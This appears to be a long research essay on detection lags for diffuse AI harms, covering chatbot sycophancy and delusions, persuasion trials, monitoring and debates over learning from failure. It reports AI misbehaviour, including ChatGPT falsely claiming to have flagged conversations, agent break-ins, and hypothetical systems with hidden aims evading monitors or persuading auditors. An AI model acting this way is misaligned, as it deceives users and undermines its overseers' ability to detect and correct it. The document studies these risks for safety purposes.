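The difference matters for what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on AI risks too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Waiting is easier to defend when a harm is slow and someone is measuring it. If a failure gives no warning, any precaution has to be in place before there is conclusive evidence.

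### Why accumulating harm gets less attention

People are slow to notice diffuse harm partly because of where they choose to look. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that people working on safety underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the *trajectory neglect thesis*.

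One example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, which makes other views harder for the person to consider. A reviewer could approve every reply and still miss the harm.

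Li and colleagues also attribute the neglect to how organisations handle failures. Engineers can reproduce a failure that has a clear record and managers can assign it to a team, but a harm that takes months to observe fits poorly into this routine. They therefore object to concluding that a product is safe for long-term use just because a sample of its answers contained nothing unacceptable. They want developers to state how long they followed users and which patterns of use they tested. They also want people to be able to report a harmful sequence of replies without picking out one offending sentence.

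Li and colleagues do not rank accumulating harms above catastrophes or assume that heavy use is bad for people. They cite a three-week study in which a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. However, they present their thesis as a position and do not measure how much attention each kind of risk gets.

The record partly supports the claim that thinly spread harm gives the least warning. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence while users' delusions grew, and the tests that could block the April update dealt mainly with malicious users. But companies also neglected identifiable incidents. Nobody read the transcripts of the 2026 break-ins for months, although safety teams worry about exactly this kind of event. Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Such disclosures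 have been rarer for diffuse harms, because a company can't disclose a slow change it hasn't measured.

### The harms nobody has noticed

The observed lags all come from harms that somebody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten harms began when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and people take one year to recognise the first, two years to recognise the second, and so on up to ten. After four years, they have recognised four harms with an average lag of two and a half years, but the average for all ten is five and a half. No chatbot harm in the record can have a lag much longer than four years, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

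The record includes only harms that people eventually noticed, so the detection delays missing from it are mostly long ones. This strengthens the case that people notice diffuse harm late, and it gives less reason to think they will still have time to correct it. If AI influence changed public opinion and everyone came to regard the new views as normal, nobody would record a failure. The known harms may therefore be the ones that gave unusually good warning.

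Concentrated failures have the same problem, though a search can reduce it. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious. It didn't depend on a victim's complaint, so it is fair evidence that few similar cases remain in those transcripts. It would still have missed any case that either the filter or Claude overlooked.

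A search of ordinary conversations is harder because nobody knows what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed for this, in which a reasoning model examines how users respond to a chatbot to find failures its developers had not thought to test for. This should work well for faults that irritate people, but it is less promising for flattery or any other influence that users welcome or never notice.

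Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose users' complaints revealed 10 harmful patterns, an audit of conversations found 20, and 5 are on both lists. The complaints revealed 5 of the audit's 20, or a quarter. If they revealed a quarter of all harmful patterns, there are about 40 in total, and 15 are on neither list.

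The estimate assumes that a pattern missed by one search is no more likely than any other pattern to be missed by the second. This is doubtful for diffuse influence, because a slant too faint for users to complain about is often too faint for an auditor to detect. The real number of unnoticed patterns would then be higher than 15.

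## What changes when the system is more capable or misaligned

The chatbots that reinforced delusions in 2025 were much weaker than the models of late 2026, and nobody had set out to cause the delusions. Influence might be harder to see if it came from a stronger system, one that somebody had directed, or one that pursued an aim of its own. But the tools for detecting influence have also improved, so future delays in detection could be longer or shorter than those of the past few years.

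### Accident, direction and a system's own aims

Suppose a chatbot makes its users slightly more hostile to a planned law on AI safety inspections. This could happen in three ways.

- Accident: the text used to train the model happened to contain more criticism of such laws than praise.
- Direction by people: a company that would have to pay for the inspections wrote the slant into the chatbot's instructions.
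- The system's own aims: the model has come to pursue something that inspectors would stop, and it turns users against the law for that reason.

Users would read much the same replies whether a slant was accidental, was directed by people or served the system's own aim, but investigators would find different things. An accidental slant usually shows up in tests as readily as in ordinary use, unless it depends on the user, as it did with the model trained on approval. If people directed the slant, there are instructions, payments and employees who know about it, any of which can expose it, but the people who hold the conversation logs may not want to search them. If the slant serves the system's own aim, there are no instructions to leak, and the model may behave differently under test.

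The evidence best supports the view that chatbots caused these harms by accident. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the risk of extinction from AI, argues that the delusions matter because chatbots encouraged them even though the chatbots could explain why this was wrong and their developers were trying to stop it. But it grants that the chatbots showed no strategy. For example, when ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

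People also deliberately use AI to influence others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) treats the use of AI in influence operations as confirmed, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use it to hold text conversations with voters. People might also give a model a hidden objective. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have trained models to pursue simple ones. Nobody has established whether an attacker could do this in practice, and experts disagree about whether security measures would prevent it.

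There is much less evidence about systems with aims of their own. The closest examples are the 2026 break-ins, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But people had set that task, and breaking into computers is very different from trying to change public opinion.

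### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If a more capable model is also more persuasive, it could do more harm before anyone notices. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes models persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group.

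| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 points for openly available models, about 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

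So a model can become more persuasive without becoming bigger. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, and the difference in persuasiveness came from later training. The March version has the same date, 27 March, as GG, the version OpenAI went back to after the April rollback. Users complained about GG's flattery, but nobody could have noticed a 3.5-point increase in persuasiveness from their own conversations. The trial results came out that July, less than four months after the release. That lag is shorter than most in this record, but detecting the increase required thousands of participants and researchers who were already studying persuasion.

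Using a second model to pick replies also raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of that size on their own computer, where no developer can examine the conversations. This probably lengthens the detection lag, L, for influence that people direct.

The later trials compared AI with people who were good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

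Letting the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. Limiting the AI to replies of about 50 words at human typing speed produced a tie with the coached debaters. Its normal replies were nearly 300 words long and appeared almost at once, so its advantage seems to come from supplying more information. The AI was also better at changing behaviour. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

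Greater persuasiveness alone should shorten L, because opinion shifts visibly sooner. But it also shortens T, the time to irreversibility, and leaves less warning time, as in the previous section's example of fast and slow shifts.

Even strong persuasion can go undetected if it reaches few people. If 5 per cent of adults each have one conversation that moves them by 10 points, the national average moves by half a point. In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the national shift would shrink to about 0.2 points, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

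### Whether the truth has an advantage

If people were harder to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, misleading influence would be weaker and easier to spot. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, in an experiment with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it.

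| Model | Change in belief after arguments for | Change after arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, truth had little advantage unless the model was told to stick to it. The exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the conspiracy, so belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that favours the truth, but someone who wants to mislead people can choose a different model.

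Corrections worked well in these experiments. In the first, GPT-4o misled people, then another copy of the model rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came straight after the conversation, and people knew which conversation it was about. Neither would be true of a slow influence that nobody has recognised.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why such conversations change minds. In two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory, they removed one ingredient of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, the full conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. Without facts or reasoned arguments, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Halving the length of the replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no clear difference.

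A reduction of 9.1 points also remained when people were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so a warning may help a little. But a label saying "this chatbot may try to persuade you" seems unlikely to protect anyone much.

This is good news when the facts are true and the overall picture is fair. But people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, and true facts can also mislead. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, about 6 per cent of its claims supporting the conspiracies were false, down from 23 per cent, yet it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It did this partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so a fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line would find little to correct.

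For now, fact-checking might catch some of the most persuasive models. In the 2025 trials, changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of the claims would be false in the most persuasive set-up. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a more capable model might persuade people without them.

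### What is likely to lengthen the lag

People noticed the chatbot delusions because they were strange. A woman who reads that her partner is the next messiah knows that something is wrong, but she would be unlikely to call a journalist because he had stopped supporting an AI law. Developers are also training chatbots to behave less strangely. *If Anyone Builds It* expects them largely to succeed, with patches that hide odd behaviour without removing its cause. Whether or not the book is right about the cause, more of the remaining influence will look ordinary as developers remove the obvious cases, and that part will probably take longer to notice.

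People may also keep a new belief to themselves. In the last conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the conspiracy rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues find this encouraging, since a belief that people don't post is less likely to spread. But it also makes the change harder to detect for researchers who rely on public posts.

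Greater trust in AI probably also lengthens the lag, though perhaps not by much. In both sets of conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In the first experiment with GPT-4o, trust in AI rose after the conversation, and it rose slightly more among people the model had misled. However, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by about 11 points in the pooled data from *Just the Facts* and earlier work.

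None of this measures whether people who trust a system check it less, but they probably do. On average, someone who checks one answer in 100 will receive five times as many answers before catching a mistake as someone who checks one in 20.

The effect of having one model serve most people is harder to predict. Such a model pushes its users in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out as those of rival chatbots might, and the total effect should become visible sooner. But if nearly everybody uses it, few people are left to compare them with. A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same model. If the developer keeps some users on an older version, a single dominant model could even be easier to check than a dozen small ones. Otherwise, detection will probably take longer.

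The biggest change could come from a system with its own aim, because its behaviour could depend on what its monitors look for. Suppose a chatbot has 100 harmful conversations a day and a monitor catches only 1 per cent of them. If the misses are random, the monitor has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 99.9 per cent chance within a week. So even a poor monitor can reveal accidental harm. But if the system has only the kinds of harmful conversation that the monitor misses, the monitor will never catch one.

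A monitor can miss influence that the system doesn't intend, either because the slant is too faint to detect or because training filtered out only the harm that a judge can see. If the system intends the influence, it also has a reason to keep evading the monitor after the developer improves it.

Monitoring is also getting harder in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warned in May 2026 that monitorability was likely to decline. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*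 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

That work is about agents carrying out long tasks, so it doesn't show that any chatbot is covertly slanting its conversations. But it weakens the assumption that monitoring will keep up as models improve. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a misaligned system might use its persuasive ability on its auditors. Their participants were members of the public, so it is an open question how much trained auditors would resist.

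### What is likely to shorten it

AI raters can now examine far more conversations than people could, and they improve as the models do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one system in use at Anthropic. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. It records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

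With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of those it labelled high priority, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is good evidence that more raters can shorten the delay in detecting harms that someone has described in advance.

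A model's ratings of its own conversations are less useful for detecting influence than for detecting misuse. Misuse usually starts with the user's request, whereas a slant is in the model's replies, and a model rating its own replies has the same blind spots it had when writing them. If Claude had an aim of its own, its assessment of itself would be very weak evidence.

Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, came to believe he had found a formula that could break the internet. Futurism reports that he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words and the chatbot wrote more than a million, according to a New York Times investigation republished as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness and broke free of the delusion after consulting another company's model, Google's Gemini.

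Gemini, given the story with no prior context, quickly judged it to be unfounded. But when the journalists tested whether Gemini could slip into the same kind of conversation, it did. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told them that a chatbot in a long conversation can have trouble recognising that it has wandered into absurdity (Longreads, 2025). The fresh start therefore probably helped as much as the different model.

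The case also shows how a report can fail to reach the developer. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, went through the whole transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reports that it had not done so, in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition. A user who believes the company already knows has less reason to contact it.

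As with AI raters, a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the user has to think of asking it. Brooks had a startling claim to check, but someone who has slowly cooled towards a brother has nothing in particular to ask about. A developer could get round this by automatically sending parts of long conversations to a fresh model, though any second model would get the same one-sided story.

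Some newer tools examine a model's *internal activity*, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Researchers can partly translate these numbers into text or search them for patterns, which might reveal that a model is pursuing something it never mentions. Anthropic's interpretability team considers these tools more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

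Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of translation, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. They should shorten the detection lag most for a system with its own aims, because there would be a hidden aim to find. They may help less with an accidental slant, which the model may not represent as a slant. Outsiders can't use these monitors on a company's private model unless the company gives them access.

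Public attention has almost certainly made harms like those of 2025 quicker to detect. Doctors now ask about chatbots, OpenAI counts signs of psychosis among its users, and researchers have tests for delusional conversations. It is less clear whether this helps with a different kind of harm. Once the public knew that rofecoxib could cause heart attacks, doctors sent in many reports of them, which helped document a risk that a trial had already found. People who have learned to watch for messianic delusions in chatbot users may be no quicker to notice a change in how their friends vote.

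### How much reassurance scarce evidence gives

There are good reasons to doubt that AI is already changing public opinion much. Participants in the 2025 trials were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. They also note that human psychology may limit how far anyone can be persuaded. More than half of the measured effect had disappeared after a month.

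There is also little documented evidence of manipulation outside experiments. The evidence on influence operations that Bengio and colleagues list in their table of threats shows that people use AI to produce content, but not how many people's minds that content changed. They also warn that such sources rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely people would be to find the influence if it existed. Let d be the probability that they would have found it by now. Assuming that nobody would report influence that wasn't there, finding nothing changes the odds that it exists as follows:

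odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a popular chatbot is shifting opinion on some question.

| Probability of having found a real effect, d | Chance of an effect after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

A lack of reported influence is very reassuring if detection is good, but it hardly changes the estimated risk if detection is poor. The covert experiments on Facebook and Reddit suggest that poor detection is the more realistic assumption for a faint shift in opinion.

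But a lack of evidence never raises the chance of influence above the 20 per cent it started from, because it is at least as likely when there is no influence. It is therefore a mistake to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well hidden the influence is. Reasons to worry have to come from other evidence, such as the persuasion trials or the known effects of training on approval.

Developers could measure d instead of guessing it. A company could recruit volunteers, give some of them a chatbot with a deliberate slant, and see whether the team that monitors conversations finds the slant without being told about it. If the team found nine out of ten such slants, then finding none in the ordinary product would be some evidence that it had none, at least of that kind.

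## What late notice does to arguments about second chances

Planting slants in a test chatbot would show how often a company notices an influence. But a second chance also depends on people learning enough from the failures they survive to avoid one they would not survive. AI researchers disagree about how likely people are to learn that much, and late notice affects the argument because it delays the learning.

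### Where the two sides agree

Yudkowsky argues that people will have to develop methods of control on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those methods with a system that could. In his 2026 essay on irretrievability, he compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, a test that a sensible thief would pass by repaying the ten dollars.

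The essay also describes NASA's Mars Observer, which lost contact three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked into its pipes during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had tested the probe on Earth, but none of the tests had reproduced eleven months in space.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects people to learn a lot from experiments and from trial and error. He complains that Yudkowsky often slides from saying there is only one critical try to saying that nothing before it can teach us anything. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks talk of a first critical try understates the value of the non-critical tries. AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and adjust.

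The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the first critical try as the first time AI systems could take over the world if they tried. He points out that people sometimes get difficult things, such as the moon landing, right the first time by practising in safer but similar enough conditions.

The positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Yudkowsky denies having said that weaker systems teach us nothing, and none of the others thinks humanity could try again after extinction. They disagree about whether the lessons from weaker systems would be enough, which depends partly on how quickly people can learn them.

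### How late notice limits learning

Suppose a system that could take over is five years away, and each new problem becomes visible only after the previous one is corrected. The chatbot delusions took between 9 and 34 months from onset to correction, depending on the starting date. Developers would therefore correct six problems in the five years if each took 9 months, but only one if each took 34. This limit applies only to problems that come to light one after another, since developers can work on unrelated problems at the same time.

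One of Carlsmith's examples depends on people noticing an AI agent's escape quickly. He considers agents that try to seize power without coordinating, and thinks people have a better chance if the attempts are spread out. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. But in 2026, developers took between two and seven months to discover break-ins by their own agents. If discovery took seven months, the second agent would escape before anyone knew about the first.

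Noticing harms late therefore weakens the case for relying on trial and error. It does not show that Yudkowsky is right, because his main concern is how well lessons carry over to a much more powerful system, and a lesson learned late may still carry over.

### Two readings of the chatbot delusions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, are worried because chatbot users' delusions continued through months of bad press while the companies were trying to stop them. They accept that chatbots have also done a lot of good, and they do not argue that chatbots will harm many more people just because they have harmed some.

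In one analogy, a chatbot is like a man called John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful and then does it to his friends. Some of those friends might have fallen ill anyway, but giving John a great deal of power would still be unwise.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. An AI company can't trace a chatbot's flattery to a specific fault in this way, so it retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

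On a more favourable reading, the episode went fairly well, and society never lost its ability to respond. A new kind of harm appeared, families and journalists made it public, and within months OpenAI had changed its model and begun to count possible cases.

Both readings have some support in the record. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025, before OpenAI's October update brought a large improvement. That improvement is only weak evidence against the idea that companies could not control the behaviour, because the two writers had expected patches to work eventually.

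OpenAI did not always try to stop the behaviour, which is a bigger problem for their reading. The company knew that the March version of GPT-4o flattered people, but kept that version for 100 days to avoid losing other improvements.

A better test of the two readings is whether a correction helps with problems that nobody trained against. When Anthropic trained Claude to flatter people less about relationships, the next model also flattered them less on other topics, though much else had changed. But nothing the companies had learned about flattery prevented the break-ins of 2026.

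Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would make good use of a clearer warning. They argue that COVID-19 gave governments every reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, yet such research continued largely unrestricted. They also expect people to get used to AI misbehaviour, so that a slightly more competent escape attempt would no longer be news. Users reacted similarly to flattery, mostly putting up with March's level but protesting at April's sudden jump. Bad press did push OpenAI to act in 2025, though, so people don't ignore every warning.

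### Planned trial and error

Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a procedure for learning from failure. Developers train a model, then audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring after release, and a serious warning sign starts the process again.

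The plan assumes that some known method would expose a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm. Anthropic expects this assumption to hold for systems about as capable as human experts but to become doubtful for systems that reason much better than people.

Retraining until a model passes the audits can also select a misaligned model that the audits missed. Suppose the audits catch 99 per cent of misaligned models and pass every good one. If half of all training attempts produce a good model, 99 per cent of the models that pass will be good. If only one attempt in a hundred does, developers will need about fifty attempts to get a pass, and the model that passes will have a roughly even chance of being misaligned. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent audits might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three auditing methods, even a handful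 of rounds could be too many.

OpenAI went through something like one round of this in April 2025, with users' complaints as the bumper. It went back one version, to a model that was also flattering but less so. If the flattery had built up over fifteen small updates, OpenAI would have had to go back much further, and each step back would have removed more of the improvements it wanted to keep.

### Five conditions for a second chance

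People get a second chance only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the AI system, and somebody is able and willing to correct it while the loss is still reversible. The chatbot delusions met these conditions unevenly.

| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The public recognised the pattern in May 2025, after cases surged | Yes, but late |
| Attribution | Transcripts connected the delusions to chatbots, but doctors still disagree about how often a chatbot is the cause | Mostly |
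| Ability to correct | OpenAI could replace its model for every user within days | Yes |
| Willingness to correct | OpenAI left a sycophantic model in place for 100 days and later brought GPT-4o back | Only partly |
| Reversible loss | Society could still change course, but some users had died | For society, not for everyone |

For society as a whole, the willingness to act came closest to failing. OpenAI released the April update despite its testers' doubts, and after the delusions became public in May, the company took until August to switch to a less flattering model.

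OpenAI could correct the fault in large part because ChatGPT runs on the company's own computers, so replacing the model once changes it for every user. Nobody could do the same for an openly available model that thousands of people had copied.

A second chance requires all five conditions to hold at once. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice the conditions are linked, so a second chance is more likely than that after a shocking case, which is easy to notice, easy to connect with a chatbot and embarrassing enough to make a company act. The link makes a second chance less likely when the problem is a faint slant in a chatbot's answers, because a company has little reason to correct something that nobody has complained about.

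### How a slow harm could become permanent

The earlier comparison of fast and slow shifts in opinion assumed that a shift becomes irreversible at some fixed size. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. Most writers on AI imagine an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

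She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. For years, AI has spread false information, destroyed jobs and enabled mass surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and the distrust built up over those years makes it harder to restore order.

A smaller invented case shows how this affects the time to irreversibility, T. Suppose 90 per cent of a town's residents would obey a flood warning, and a chatbot that encourages distrust of officials lowers that share by 3 points a year. After ten years the share is 60 per cent, but no harm is visible. Then the river floods, and 40 per cent of residents stay at home despite the warning. T depended on the date of the flood, which no study of the chatbot could have predicted.

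Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But the world got through the pandemic, so it is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects last forever. She also considers the objection that so many interacting causes would be impossible to track, and answers that the complexity is real and people should build systems to monitor it. That is reasonable, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so we can't yet use her hypothesis to work out how long T is.

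*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no trigger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position without any AI system seeking power.

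Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, a government might tax AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Chatbots contribute to this mainly through culture. They can offer affection and patience that many people can't easily get from anyone else, and Kulveit and colleagues expect new forms of manipulation to arrive faster than people learn to resist them. They warn that the process could undermine the usual ways society corrects its mistakes. It would also be hard to measure, because there is often no independent standard for judging how well an institution serves people. Douglas and Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's coauthors, later helped measure disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which covers one small part of the problem.

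The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, and would understand it much better by then. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those doing well. National leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay considers a few people ending up with most of the power much more likely than everyone losing it.

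These are good objections to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but they rely on people being able to see the harm. The essay also describes a world in which people would not want to see it. In that world, people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, companies supply those systems, and users take warnings from anyone else as an attack on their status. Users gave high approval to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, which suggests that demand for such systems could exist.

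Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts describe only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who would fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. This criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest but think AI-run security forces could suppress it.

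Jedlička is right that neither paper explains when resistance would succeed. To succeed, people probably need to know what they are resisting. The Luddites could see the looms that were replacing them, whereas users of a slanted chatbot may not know anything has changed.

### Influence on the people who would order the correction

People can also resist the correction. Jedlička expects some people who bond with AI systems to advocate for them publicly. Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in response to users' protests. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, so the correction came about six months late for people who kept using it until then.

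A chatbot can affect how people feel about chatbots, and those feelings influence whether anyone orders a correction. The response time, R, may therefore grow along with the harm. Rofecoxib, by contrast, damaged patients' hearts without making patients or regulators view the drug more favorably.

Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability contains a mechanical parallel. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake.

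A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a correction would take R₀ years if people started at once, and each year of unnoticed influence adds k years by making them more reluctant. Then R = R₀ + kL, and the condition for a second chance, T > L + R, becomes

L < (T − R₀) / (1 + k)

If T is ten years and R₀ is one year, the longest tolerable detection lag is nine years when the influence doesn't affect people's willingness to act (k = 0). The limit falls to six years if k is 0.5 and to three years if k is 2.

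A correction can also become politically impossible while the loss is still reversible. The invented chatbot turns its users against a law on AI safety inspections. If support for the law starts at 60 per cent of voters and falls by 2 points a year, the majority is gone after five years. People who recognise the influence in the third year can still win a vote, but in the sixth year they would lose it, even if opinion could in principle still recover decades later.

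Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar case that didn't involve AI, the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Many countries eventually restricted smoking, so the example shows that influence can delay a correction for decades, but not that it can prevent one forever.

Much influence would have no such effect. A chatbot that sets two brothers against each other doesn't make either of them oppose a better chatbot, unless he has also grown attached to the first one. The danger is greatest when the influence changes how much people trust AI, how much they like a product, or whom they believe when somebody criticises it. The conspiracy experiment provides a little evidence of the first, since it left people trusting AI more.

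### When outsiders can still correct it

A strong reply to all this is that the influence doesn't reach everyone. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 7 billion people don't use it every week. Most of the people who raised the alarm about the delusions had not been affected themselves, such as the teacher who read her partner's chat logs and the journalists who followed up such stories. A rival chatbot, Gemini, helped Allan Brooks out of his delusion. Not everyone has to remain unaffected, only enough of the people who can act.

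The protection this gives depends on who makes the decision. Suppose 60 per cent of non-users want to correct a chatbot's slant, but only 40 per cent of its users do. If 30 per cent of voters use the chatbot, 54 per cent of all voters will favour the correction. If a regulator decides instead, and 90 per cent of its officials use the chatbot, only 42 per cent of the officials will favour it. Low use among the general public therefore gives little protection if the engineers, auditors and lawmakers all rely on the system for their work.

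Outsiders may also be unaffected but unable to help, because they can't see the conversations. If they find a problem, the users may not believe them. Rival systems, including Gemini, offer less protection if they share the same weakness. People who never use a chatbot can also pick up its opinions from friends who do.

Companies and regulators can guard against this by deciding on the correction before the influence begins. A company could publish a limit on how sycophantic its models may be and commit to withdrawing any model that exceeds it. A regulator could keep some auditors who don't use the product, along with an early version of the model for comparison. Later officials or executives who had come to like the product could still abolish these safeguards, but they would have to do so openly, and outsiders could ask why.
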